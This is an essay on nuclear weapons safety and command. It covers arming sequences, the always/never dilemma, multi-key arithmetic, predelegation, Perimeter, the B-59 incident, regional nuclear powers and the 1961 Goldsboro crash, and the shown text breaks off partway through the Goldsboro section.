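# Nuclear weapons accidents and the limits of control: locks, false alarms, deterrence and what they imply for AI

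## How a nuclear weapon is armed, who may order its use, and how control can fail

Nuclear weapons are bombs and missile warheads that get their explosive energy from the nuclei of atoms. The United States used two against Japan in August 1945, no state has used one in war since, and nine states now have arsenals. Their owners want the weapons to work whenever the proper authority gives the order, and never to go off otherwise. Insiders in the US programme call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The two halves of the rule conflict because a weapon that a crew can fire within minutes, even from a damaged base and over failing radio links, is more prone to accident and misuse than one stored in pieces in a vault.

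Engineers, officers and political leaders have worked on that conflict for about eighty years. In that time, bombers have crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard, and warning centres have reported attacks that were not happening. No accident is known to have caused a nuclear explosion, and no false alarm has led to a launch, though experts disagree about how much of this was due to design and how much to luck. AI researchers have taken an interest in this record because they too worry that powerful systems may not do what their owners intend.

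The public evidence is richest for the United States, and it does not automatically apply to other countries. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019) reports on a workshop of fifty specialists in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It found that the nuclear-armed states run technically dissimilar systems and have no common performance standards.

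### The explosive, the core and the second stage

A nuclear weapon's energy begins with fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, chiefly uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small or thinly spread piece of metal, called subcritical, most of the neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. Squeezing the metal hard enough pushes the nuclei closer together, so fewer neutrons escape and each round of fissions is larger than the one before. The metal is then supercritical, and dozens of rounds take only about a millionth of a second, according to the Department of Defense's *Basic Nuclear Physics and Weapons Effects*.

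A designer therefore has to keep the metal subcritical for years and then make it supercritical in an instant, usually by implosion. A layer of chemical high explosive surrounds the fissile core, or "pit", and drives the core inward when the explosive detonates on all sides at once. Most modern designs also put a few grams of hydrogen isotopes inside the core. The heat of fission makes these nuclei fuse, releasing neutrons that cause more fission, a process called boosting.

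In a hydrogen bomb, the imploding fission device just described is the first stage, or primary. Its X-rays carry energy to a separate second stage, the secondary, where fusion fuel ignites and releases neutrons that cause a great deal more fission. The secondary does nothing unless the primary works, and the primary yields little or nothing unless it implodes properly. The danger of an accidental nuclear explosion therefore depends largely on what might set off the chemical explosive and how evenly it would detonate.

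A bullet or a hard fall may well set off the high explosive at one point. The blast then spreads unevenly and should scatter the core without compressing it enough for a large chain reaction. Whether it does depends on the design, and a weapon that meets this condition is called one-point safe. The Department of Defense now requires that if detonation begins at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The chemical explosion can still spread plutonium over the countryside, even when the nuclear yield is zero. A one-point-safe weapon also explodes with its full force if its own electrical system fires the detonators as designed, because one-point safety covers only detonations that start at a single point.

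That electrical system makes up much of a bomb's contents. *Nuclear Weapons Technology 101 for Policy Wonks* (Goodwin, 2021) shows a disassembled B-61, a type of bomb in the US stockpile since 1966. The nuclear explosive is one fairly small metal cylinder among many other parts, which control the bomb's delivery to its target.

A complete weapon can release its nuclear energy once it has gone through what the Department of Defense's *Glossary* calls "the prescribed arming, fusing, and firing sequence". Arming makes the circuits live, for instance by starting a battery and closing a safety switch. Fuzing (the usual spelling) determines when the weapon explodes, using timers or other sensors that detect when it has reached the right point. Firing sends a burst of electricity to the detonators. Modern designs make the early steps depend on signals that an accident is unlikely to produce. On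 the W88, a warhead for submarine missiles, the assembly checks for a correct code, the expected physical conditions and an authorised flight. A manager at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons, explained these checks in Laboratory Equipment's *With Redesigned ‘Brains,’ W88 Nuclear Warhead Reaches Milestone*.

### From separate cores to sealed pits

Early American bombs needed much less of this machinery for their safety, because crews kept the fissile material apart from the high explosive until it was time to arm. A bomb with no core cannot produce a nuclear explosion, whatever happens to the aeroplane, and anyone with access can check by looking. R. N. Brodie of Sandia later described this as safety in a "visible and almost absolute manner". His internal history, dated 1987, is among the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's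 *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). (The Archive is a research institute at George Washington University, not a government body.)

In the late 1950s the armed forces began to receive sealed-pit weapons, which have the core permanently inside the explosive. They wanted these weapons because they could be used sooner. A 1958 Joint Chiefs of Staff paper required part of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force, to be on "continual alert status fully armed and ready for instant implementation" of war plans, which was hard to meet with removable cores. For many years the Navy insisted on a removable component that the local commander would hold until the decision to fire, but for missiles inside a submarine the delay in inserting it was "intolerable", in the words of William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official whose history the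 National Security Archive (2022) obtained.

Once the core was permanently inside the weapon, safety depended on switches, interlocks and procedures. The Joint Chiefs called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor" because "four separate control mechanisms" had to operate to set off the weapon. In August 1958, a briefing officer assured President Eisenhower that with proper controls the probability "approaches zero". Because the weapons were new, these assurances were based almost entirely on analysis of the mechanisms rather than experience with them.

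Sandia's engineers were less comfortable than the generals. A February 1959 study, apparently by a young physicist named Carl Carlson, put the risk of a spontaneous nuclear detonation at one in a hundred million, but that figure excluded human error, and Carlson gave much of his attention to people. The standard control in a bomber, a box called the T-249, was a switch on a panel, and Carlson wanted protection against mistakes, sabotage and "impulsive or psychotic actions" by anyone who could reach it. He concluded that absolute safety was incompatible with a useful weapon, and that safety had become a matter of "playing percentages".

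The change from separate cores to sealed pits matters more than any of these numbers. When the core is in another container, a nuclear explosion requires somebody to fetch it and put it in. A sealed weapon relies instead on switches, which can fail through damage, stray current or carelessness and may still look sound afterwards. Sealed pits also put plutonium next to high explosive on every flight. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency that built the weapons), warned in 1958 that a crash could scatter plutonium well beyond the blast and force an evacuation. Accidents in Spain and Greenland in the next decade did scatter plutonium, which then had to be cleaned up.

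### From the sensor to the crew

A working weapon is only the last part of a larger system. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system, including satellites, radars, command posts, cables and radio receivers. The system grew piece by piece over decades, and nobody designed it as a whole.

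Infrared satellites first detect the heat of a missile within minutes of launch, and ground radars then track it. Staff compare the reports and judge whether an attack is under way. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, they look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, because a fault in one should not affect the other. For North America, the final assessment also includes the personal judgement of the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. The president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs then receive the assessment in an emergency conference.

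Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Advisers may argue, but the president does not need their consent. By statute, the chain of command runs from the president through the defense secretary to the senior commanders, "unless the president directs otherwise". Bruce Blair, a leading authority on nuclear command, wrote in *Loose Cannons* (2020) that this exception was probably why the launch protocol skips the secretary.

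The decision reaches the forces as an emergency action message, a coded order that crews can authenticate. The Pentagon or Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska can send it, as can aircraft if an attack has destroyed the fixed centres. Crews of land-based missiles and submarines cannot launch without a code from outside, and bomber crews need one to arm their weapons. Some weapons also have their own coded locks. The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people wherever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorised act by the other.

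An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under half an hour, and detection, assessment and the conference use up part of that time. Under launch on warning, which means firing back on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead has landed, the president would have only minutes to decide. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot be recalled after launch.

### Four ways to fail

An *accidental detonation* is a nuclear explosion that nobody intended. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and a single switch set to "safe" prevented one of the falling hydrogen bombs from exploding.

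*Unauthorised use* is a deliberate act by someone without a valid order. A safety review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could have tampered with the shielding around the launch circuits, equipment the Navy already relied on, and sent a missile into powered flight. There is no indication that anyone tried, but the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes.

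*Authorised use on false information* is harder to guard against, since every part of the chain after the error may work correctly. Warning systems have produced false reports of attack more than once, and a president who believed one could give a valid order. In 1961 Sandia's engineers listed the dangers as equipment malfunction, damage from the environment, human accident and deliberate unauthorised acts, all of which concern a weapon that goes off without a proper order. They were working on the part of the problem that engineering could address, and no switch or lock in a warhead can stop a valid order based on a false report.

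*Failure to fire when ordered* gets less public attention, though military planners measure it closely. Strategic Command even estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid message and carry out every step it requires, as the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) explains from a released instruction. For the weapon's arrival on target the Pentagon multiplies three probabilities:

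probability of arrival = system reliability × survival before launch × penetration of defences

If each were 0.9 (an invented figure, to show the arithmetic), the product would be about 0.73. Planners can compensate by aiming a second weapon at the same target, which raises the chance that at least one arrives to about 0.93 if the two fail independently. They have no similar remedy for accidents. A second weapon can also burn, fall or go missing, so the usual remedy for a failure of "always" slightly raises the risk of a failure of "never".

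The president's decision involves the same tension. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, sorts the possible outcomes by whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. If there is no attack and no launch, the result is a close call. If the attack is real and the president responds, deterrence has failed, but the system has done what its builders intended. He calls the other two cases disasters. In one, an uncertain president does not respond to a real attack. In the other, the president responds to an imaginary attack with a launch that cannot be recalled. If the time and evidence are fixed, a president who is more willing to wait is less likely to launch by mistake but more likely to fail to respond to a real attack. Only better information or more time reduces both risks.

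### Control over devices, people and escalation

"Control" has at least three meanings here, and arguments about the nuclear record often go wrong by switching between them. Control over the device means that the weapon releases nuclear energy only when it receives the proper signals, even in a fire or a crash. Control over people means that those who can reach, launch or order the use of the weapons, including mechanics and submarine captains, act only within their authority. This is hardest to apply at the top, because the person who gives the order also has the right to give it. Control over escalation concerns what happens after a crisis or war begins, including whether a government can stop.

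Official safety programmes deal mainly with devices and people. The current US order on the subject, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), uses "surety" to mean safety, security and use control, which a state can try to build into its own weapons and procedures. But escalation also depends on the adversary, who always "gets a vote", as Hayes and colleagues put it, and who may be acting on bad information too.

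These forms of control need to be judged separately, because good performance in one is weak evidence about another. A warhead that would survive any fire can still be launched on a false alarm by a loyal crew following a lawful order. But the forms of control are not independent. In a 1959 study, Carlson worried that an accidental explosion "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". Two governments would then have perhaps half an hour to resolve a crisis caused by a fault in one bomb.

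## The always/never dilemma and the delegation of launch authority

The political scientist Peter Feaver developed the engineers' always/never rule into a theory of command in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of American nuclear weapons. He called the conflict between the rule's two halves the always/never dilemma. "Always" requires positive control, the assurance that crews will use the weapons when the legitimate authority orders it. "Never" requires negative control, the assurance that no weapon will go off by accident and that nobody will use one without that order.

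Scott Sagan adopted the phrase in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false warnings in the US nuclear forces. In a passage transcribed by the blogger Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan lists what politicians demanded of the military during the Cold War. Commanders had to be able to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at any time, even after a catastrophic attack on the United States. They also had to prevent every serious accident and unauthorised use. Sagan concluded that the commands had been "asked to do the impossible". He judged that they did worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected, and he attributed their failures to the limits of organisations in general rather than to incompetence in these commands.

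The main threat to "always" is decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders or cuts their links to the forces before they can order a reply. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux notes that a state that fears decapitation can keep its weapons fully assembled, while one that fears accidents or its own officers more can keep them in pieces and risk losing them before they are ready. Arceneaux counts it as unauthorised use when a commander fires because enemy troops are about to overrun his position, though such an officer may well think he is doing his duty.

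In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand to "always" and "never", that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones. This demand is separate because generals who never made a mistake could satisfy the first two and still leave the choice of nuclear war to people nobody elected. But reserving the decision for one elected official creates a weak point, because an enemy then has to reach only that person.

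Governments can organise command in two ways. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the decision to use nuclear weapons and much of the physical means of carrying it out, for instance by storing warheads apart from missiles. Under delegative control, officers in the field hold usable weapons and have some freedom to decide. Officers do not always have both the authority and the ability to fire. An officer may have permission in certain circumstances but lack a code, or may have everything he needs except permission.

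### Arithmetic with two and three keys

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how far the two demands conflict. Suppose a launch depends on officers who each hold a key. Each officer fails to act on a true order 2% of the time, because of doubt, illness or a broken radio. Each also acts wrongly on 1% of the occasions when something could tempt or mislead them into firing without a true order. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so one officer's mistake does not make another's more likely.

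| Keys needed for a launch | True order obeyed | Wrong use |
|---|---|---|
| The only keyholder's | 98% | 1% |
| Both of two | 96.04% | 0.01% |
| Either of two | 99.96% | 1.99% |
| Any two of three | 99.88% | 0.03% |

Suppose each officer independently carries out a true order with probability 0.98 and acts wrongly with probability 0.01. If two officers must both act, a true order succeeds with probability 0.98², or about 0.96, and the probability of wrong use is 0.01², or 0.0001. If either can act alone, a true order fails with probability 0.02², or 0.0004, but the probability of wrong use rises to 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. If two of three officers must act, the system fails only when at least two err in the same direction. The probability of wrong use is then 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003.

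With two officers, the government can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Compared with a single keyholder, requiring both keys makes wrong use a hundred times rarer but nearly doubles failures to obey, from 2% to 3.96%. Accepting either key makes failures to obey rarer but nearly doubles wrong use. With three officers, requiring any two keys makes both errors rarer than with a single keyholder, because no officer can start or block a launch alone. Five officers under majority rule would do better still, obeying about 99.99% of true orders, with wrong use at about 0.001%.

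The trade-off is strict when the people, equipment and information are fixed and only the rule can change. It eases when a government adds parts that fail independently. Coded locks in the weapons (permissive action links, or PALs) can also ease it, because they let a crew keep a complete weapon ready without being able to use it. Each addition makes the system more complex. A third officer needs vetting, training and a working link to the other two, and a longer procedure has more steps that an attack could interrupt.

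Independence is also hard to achieve. If half of each officer's 1% risk comes from a shared cause, such as a forged message that convinces everyone at once, the chance of wrong use under the two-in-three rule rises from 0.03% to about 0.51%. Adding more officers who trust the same message could not bring it below 0.5%.

The percentages apply to each occasion, and opportunities for wrong use arise more often than orders to launch. No American president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, but crews have been on duty with the weapons every day. If each opportunity carried a 0.01% chance of wrong use, the probability of at least one wrong use in ten thousand opportunities would be about 63%.

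### The W47: a safety device that disabled warheads

Equipment can also fail from a shared cause, as happened with the W47 warhead of the Polaris submarine missile. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, give an insider account from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed the warhead. Livermore had not managed to make the W47 one-point safe before the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1958. The moratorium lasted until 1961 and prevented the tests needed for a better design.

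The designers fitted a mechanical safing device instead. Historians of the programme usually describe it as a neutron-absorbing wire that sat inside the hollow core until a small motor pulled it out during arming. With the wire in place, an accidental blast could not start a chain reaction of any size. Similar devices had worked in other weapons, and the designers "had every confidence" in this one.

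The mechanism then corroded. When technicians examined a sample of warheads, the device failed to finish arming in many of them, so a large fraction of the W47s would have been duds, and that fraction was growing as the weapons aged. Miller and colleagues give no percentage, though popular histories put it as high as three quarters. Livermore found no workable repair and replaced the whole primary with one that was one-point safe without moving parts. It needed a nuclear test to certify the change. Miller and colleagues wrote in defence of continued nuclear testing, and the W47 suits their argument, but technicians found the corrosion by inspecting stored warheads.

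Planners usually guard against failure by aiming a second weapon at the same target, but this helps less when one flaw affects the whole stock. In the previous section's invented example, the probability of arrival was 0.73 for one weapon and 0.93 for at least one of two. If half the warheads were duds, the probabilities of a working warhead arriving would fall to about 0.36 and 0.60, but planners who did not know about the corrosion would still count on 0.93.

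The safing device had made the W47 safer in a crash but less likely to work in a war, as expected from the always/never dilemma. The replacement was both safer and more reliable, so the trade-off in this warhead came largely from the limits on what Livermore could test at the time.

Safety worries have also taken weapons out of use directly. After scientists realised that their tests of the B28 bomb had not covered the worst case for one-point safety, production slowed drastically, and the Strategic Air Command put missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension. The Pentagon now ranks its requirements to resolve such conflicts. In the ranking Miller and colleagues describe, nuclear safety comes first and operational reliability fourth, below both size and weight and the prevention of plutonium scatter. When designers cannot fully meet two requirements, they compromise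 on the lower-ranked one.

### Eisenhower's instructions for a dead or missing president

A reliable warhead will not deter an enemy who can kill everyone authorised to order its launch. Eisenhower responded with predelegation, giving commanders authority in advance in case he could not act. An authorisation of May 1957 allowed the armed forces to use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or his successor. According to Feaver and Geers, Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself. He also told his defense secretary, Thomas Gates, to have the commanders briefed in person so that they would all understand the letter and spirit of the document.

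Eisenhower reluctantly agreed to the policy. Delegation was easiest to justify for nuclear-armed air defence missiles, which are useful for only a few minutes and would explode mainly over the United States and Canada. But using them would mean nuclear explosions over or near allies who had not been asked, and at a meeting in June 1958 he invoked Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, to explain why civil authorities would want to keep control. The delegated authority extended well beyond air defence. Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders could order nuclear use in some circumstances. One of them, General Lauris Norstad, the NATO commander in Europe, had prior authority during the Cuban missile crisis to respond to a Soviet attack on Western Europe.

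Feaver and Geers defend predelegation chiefly by comparing it with the alternatives. A strike on Washington could kill most of the legal line of succession, which runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, and few of the survivors would know the war plans. Letting command pass automatically down the military hierarchy has a weaker legal basis and could produce "multiple presidents" if an official's communications came back and then failed again. Advance instructions are the president's own orders and cost almost nothing. A president who regains contact can in principle take control back, although Feaver and Geers doubt that this would work well in a fast-moving crisis.

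The main objection to predelegation is that it gives a commander the ability to launch without authorisation. Because it exists for cases in which nobody can reach the political leaders, the commander must already have every code and credential that a launch requires. He can therefore make an unauthorised order look valid to everyone below him. A lock that depends on a code from the president cannot be used to stop him, because it would also block the launches that predelegation is meant to allow. The state has to rely on the commander's integrity and on his reading of the instructions.

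Both could differ from what the president intended. General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. A first strike based on his own interpretation of intelligence is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's plea for "utmost discretion", and LeMay's statement shows that even a loyal commander could be dangerous.

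Orders written in advance can also be wrong for the situation that arises. If the president was dead or missing, the Furtherance plan called, in certain circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Officers following it might have attacked a country that had done nothing. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would let commanders strike one country without the other and would make the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear.

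In 1976 the United States reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of the launch authority it had predelegated. American planners were still debating predelegation in the 1980s. It is not publicly known whether any of it remains in place.

### What happened aboard the B-59

Historians still argue about whether the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 had permission to use his nuclear torpedo. The B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that Moscow sent towards Cuba in October 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. American destroyers trapped it on 27 October, at the height of the missile crisis, and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow that these charges would be a signal to surface, but the warning apparently never reached the submarines. The Americans did not know about the nuclear torpedoes.

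The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team aboard. He recalled stifling heat, bad air and explosions close to the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow, thought war might already have begun, and angrily ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. After talking to Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and to the boat's political officer, he calmed down and surfaced.

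Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other three submarines, doubted that Savitsky gave any such order. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov placed the danger after the boat had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing their guns. He said a startled captain could easily have dived and concluded that he was at war. In the popular story, three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused, but Orlov's account describes only a consultation. The formal rule required an order from Moscow to use the weapon, but the captains later gave conflicting accounts of what senior officers had told them orally before they sailed.

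Orlov's story is therefore plausible but uncertain, and the witnesses' accounts do not establish that one man's vote prevented a nuclear war. It is better established that a crew out of touch with its government had a nuclear weapon and took harassment by destroyers for a possible attack, and that the crew could use the torpedo without a coded signal from Moscow. If Arkhipov did restrain Savitsky, he acted as a second keyholder, and he was on this submarine rather than another because the brigade's staff had to sail on one of them. The officers also shared the same heat, noise and ignorance of events above, so their errors would have been far from independent.

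### Perimeter and the letters of last resort

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed the leadership. Its designers tested it in 1984, and it entered service in 1985. The fullest descriptions come from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet command systems, and Bruce Blair, who brought it to public attention in 1993. In their account, the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the shock, light and radiation of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether communications with the high command still worked. If the sensors detected explosions and the links had failed, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

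Yarynich maintained that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter and rejected it, so a launch would still depend on the officers in the bunker. Feaver and Geers, however, use the system as an example of automatic retaliation, which its nickname, "Dead Hand," also suggests. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation, but outsiders cannot verify how the present version works.

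Perimeter served "always", but it may also have reduced one of the dangers under "never". A leader who fears decapitation has a strong reason to launch on the first warning, before he knows whether it is real, but he can wait if he trusts the system to retaliate after his death. Predelegation has the same advantage, which the usual objection to it overlooks. Both arrangements increase the risk of unauthorised or mistaken use by subordinates but reduce the pressure for an authorised launch on false information. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable the subordinates and sensors are. Perimeter's bunker crew would know little beyond what the system reported, so they could not easily correct its mistakes. Because Moscow kept Perimeter secret, it could not discourage an American attempt at decapitation, though it might have calmed Soviet leaders.

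Britain deals with the same problem through written orders. Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", which is kept in a safe aboard every missile submarine. It tells the captain what to do if an attack has cut off the political leadership. Only the prime minister knows the contents, which might be an order to retaliate, an order not to, or permission for the captain to decide.

Arceneaux and Feaver's chapter in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan, eds., 2022) classifies the British system as delegative at all times. The Royal Navy has full custody of the missiles on patrol, and no technical lock prevents a crew from launching them. Britain's armed forces successfully resisted such locks. The missiles normally have no targets set, and preparing them could take days, but the crew has the targeting information on board. In peacetime the crew is able to launch but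 not authorized to, and the prime minister's letter may give it that authority after an attack.

This arrangement is less dangerous than it sounds because an enemy cannot find the submarine. Waiting a day does not put the captain's missiles at much greater risk, so he has no reason to fire quickly and can use the time to find out whether Britain still has a government. The remaining risk is that a crew acts together without orders, or wrongly concludes from a long silence that its country has been destroyed.

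### When regional nuclear powers hand over control

Most nuclear-armed states have smaller arsenals and less money than the superpowers had, and some have less stable governments. Arceneaux and Feaver argue that the old division between assertive and delegative control describes these states badly, because any government that wants to use its weapons must at some point hand control to the soldiers who deliver them. They instead classify states by when this happens. Delegative systems give field forces the ability to launch before a crisis begins, assertive systems do so late in a crisis, and conditional systems keep the weapons centralised in peacetime but release them early in a crisis. Arceneaux and Feaver's evidence runs to about 2022 and is thin for Israel, North Korea and present-day France.

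| State | Peacetime arrangement | When field forces gain the ability to launch |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Navy has complete missiles on patrol, with no technical lock | Already in peacetime |
| France | Military custody; experts disagree on whether submarine crews need a code | Already in peacetime during the Cold War; unclear now |
| China | Warheads apart from missiles, with a political commissar at the stores | Late in a crisis |
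| Israel (undeclared) | Warheads probably apart from aircraft and land-based missiles | Late in a crisis |
| South Africa (until 1991) | Each weapon in two halves, in separate vaults | Late in a crisis |
| India | Warheads traditionally apart from missiles, under civilian control | Late in a crisis |
| Pakistan | Warheads apart from missiles and partly disassembled | Early in a crisis |
| North Korea | A party committee holds the warheads; no known technical locks | Early in a crisis |

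Pakistan is an example of conditional control. In peacetime its warheads are partly disassembled, and a National Command Authority oversees them. The prime minister chairs the authority, but the army-led Strategic Plans Division has the real power. Pakistan's army is weaker than India's, and Pakistan wants India to believe that even a limited invasion could lead to nuclear war. It therefore plans to assemble weapons and give field commanders the ability to use them as a crisis grows. The weapons probably have simple code locks, but technical teams at the bases can apparently bypass them. The locks thus protect mainly against thieves and rogue officers in peacetime, and do much less to prevent a hasty launch during a crisis, when one is most likely.

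Arceneaux and Feaver see three dangers in this arrangement. If Pakistan assembles weapons as a precaution, India could mistake this for preparation to attack. Commanders gain influence just as political leaders need to coordinate military moves with diplomacy. And control shifts when information is at its worst. In a separate essay on strategic stability, Arceneaux argues that early delegation makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side has crossed a declared red line.

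South Africa chose the opposite arrangement. The president had to send orders to two ministers, who passed codes down parallel chains of command, and each bomb was kept in two halves and had a mechanical lock. South Africa could accept the delay because it faced no major external threat. India is harder to explain by external threat alone, since it has nuclear-armed rivals on two borders and still keeps tight political control. Arceneaux and Feaver attribute this to India's doctrine of using nuclear weapons only in retaliation and its deliberate exclusion of the military from nuclear decisions. However, India has begun to put some missiles in sealed canisters with their warheads already attached, which weakens the physical part of that control.

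Across the eight states, the threat of conventional invasion explains early delegation better than the threat of nuclear attack. France during the Cold War, Pakistan and North Korea all faced stronger conventional forces, and all planned to release weapons early or had already done so. The conventional threat does not explain why Britain kept delegative control after the Soviet Union collapsed. Arceneaux and Feaver attribute that to the long influence of Britain's armed services and to bureaucratic inertia. With so few cases and so many possible causes, these patterns may not hold in other states.

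In September 2022, North Korea adopted a law under which an attack on its nuclear command system would trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". The law may be mostly a warning to anyone who plans to kill Kim Jong Un. If it describes a real procedure, someone other than Kim must be able to carry it out, which is hard to reconcile with the government's fear of its own officers.

### When a legitimate leader gives a reckless order

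Negative control does not protect against a reckless launch order from the person authorized to give it. Officers who receive a launch order from an American president are responsible for checking that it is authentic, not for judging whether it is wise. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Air Force missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later forced him out of the service.

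Senior officials have occasionally tried to add their own check on the president's launch authority. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary in 1974, later said he had told commanders during Richard Nixon's last days in office to refer unusual orders to him, though no written instruction has been found. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded officers at the Pentagon's command center of the launch procedures and of his own part in them. Neither man had the legal power to veto a presidential order. Blocking one might have prevented a disaster, but it would also have taken the decision away from the only elected person in the chain.

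General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told a Senate committee in 2017 that an officer's duty to refuse illegal orders applies to nuclear orders too. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, he said he did not know exactly. The duty does not extend to lawful orders, even disastrous ones.

Feaver, who testified at the same hearing, distinguished between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. In the first case, warning of an attack has come in, and minutes may matter. In the second, no event has forced a decision. The president would need many people to cooperate in an unexpected strike, and they would have time to ask questions.

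This distinction explains why most proposals for reform apply only to the first use of nuclear weapons. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed that, before a first strike, the defense secretary should certify that the order is authentic and the attorney general should certify that it is legal. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to prohibit a first strike unless Congress has declared war and authorized the strike. Congress has not passed the bill. Opponents argue that allies rely on the American threat to use nuclear weapons first if a conventional war goes badly, and that an adversary would take that threat less seriously if carrying it out required several people's approval.

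In terms of the keyholder example, these reforms replace one key with a rule that requires several. This makes wrong use rarer but failure to act more common, though the added risk of failing to act is smaller for first use because there is normally more time. The benefit again depends on how independent the keyholders are. The president appoints the defense secretary and the attorney general and can dismiss both, so a determined president might replace an official who refused. The leaders of Congress would be more independent but harder to reach quickly, and the courts might not accept their veto because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief.

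## The 1961 Goldsboro accident and other accidents to the weapon itself

Rules about who may order a launch do not help when a bomb falls from an aircraft that is breaking up. Two hydrogen bombs fell this way near Goldsboro, North Carolina, shortly after midnight on 24 January 1961. Historians can trace what happened inside each bomb because weapons engineers examined the recovered parts. Bickelman (1961) listed the condition of each one for Sandia in *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base*.

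The aircraft, a B-52 carrying two Mark 39 bombs, was on airborne alert, a programme that kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker's crew noticed fuel leaking from the bomber's right wing. The pilot stayed over the ocean to burn off fuel, but the leak became a rupture and 37,000 pounds of fuel escaped in two minutes. He still had control, so the base told him to come in to land. At about 10,000 feet he began a simulated landing, a normal precaution, and lost control when all or part of a wing apparently came off. Five of the eight men aboard survived. They reported that both bombs were still in the aircraft when they bailed out, with every switch at "safe".

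### What investigators found in the two bombs

To arm a Mark 39 for a deliberate drop, the crew had to pull out safing pins with a lanyard that ran to the cockpit. They also had to send a 28-volt signal from the T-249 control box to turn a switch inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm". A separate readiness switch required a second crew member to confirm the release.

The fall triggered the rest of the sequence. As the bomb left the bay, rods slid out of a pulse generator, which supplied the first electrical power. During the descent, pressure switches closed, the parachute opened and a timer ran. When the timer finished, it activated a high-voltage battery. When the bomb landed, a crush switch sent the firing signal.

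When the fuselage came apart in the Goldsboro accident, the lanyard attached in the crew's compartment pulled out the pins, which was the first of the two tasks meant for the crew. On the bomb that investigators called Weapon 1, the holes around the pins were undamaged, so the pins had come out in roughly the normal direction.

| Component | Weapon 1 | Weapon 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safing pins and arming rods | Out | Out |
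| Low-voltage battery | Fired | Fired |
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| Timer | Ran to the end | Stopped at impact after 12 to 15 seconds |
| High-voltage battery | Fired | Did not fire |
| Arm/safe switch | At "safe" | Indicator at "arm", contacts broken |
| Tritium, the gas for boosting | Still in its reservoir | Still in its reservoir |

Weapon 1 came down under its parachute and stood upright with its nose about 18 inches into the soil. It had gone through the whole sequence of a deliberate drop, and the crush switch had sent its signal. The arm/safe switch blocked the firing circuit because it had never received the 28-volt signal from the cockpit. Investigators found that a second switch, on the high-voltage side, was also at "safe", but Bickelman credited only the arm/safe switch with preventing the explosion.

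The T-249 was the control box in the crew's compartment, although summaries by the National Security Archive give that name to this switch. The compartment burned, and investigators, who recovered only pieces of the boxes, could not tell which setting the crew had left them on. They inferred from the state of the bombs that the controls had been at "safe".

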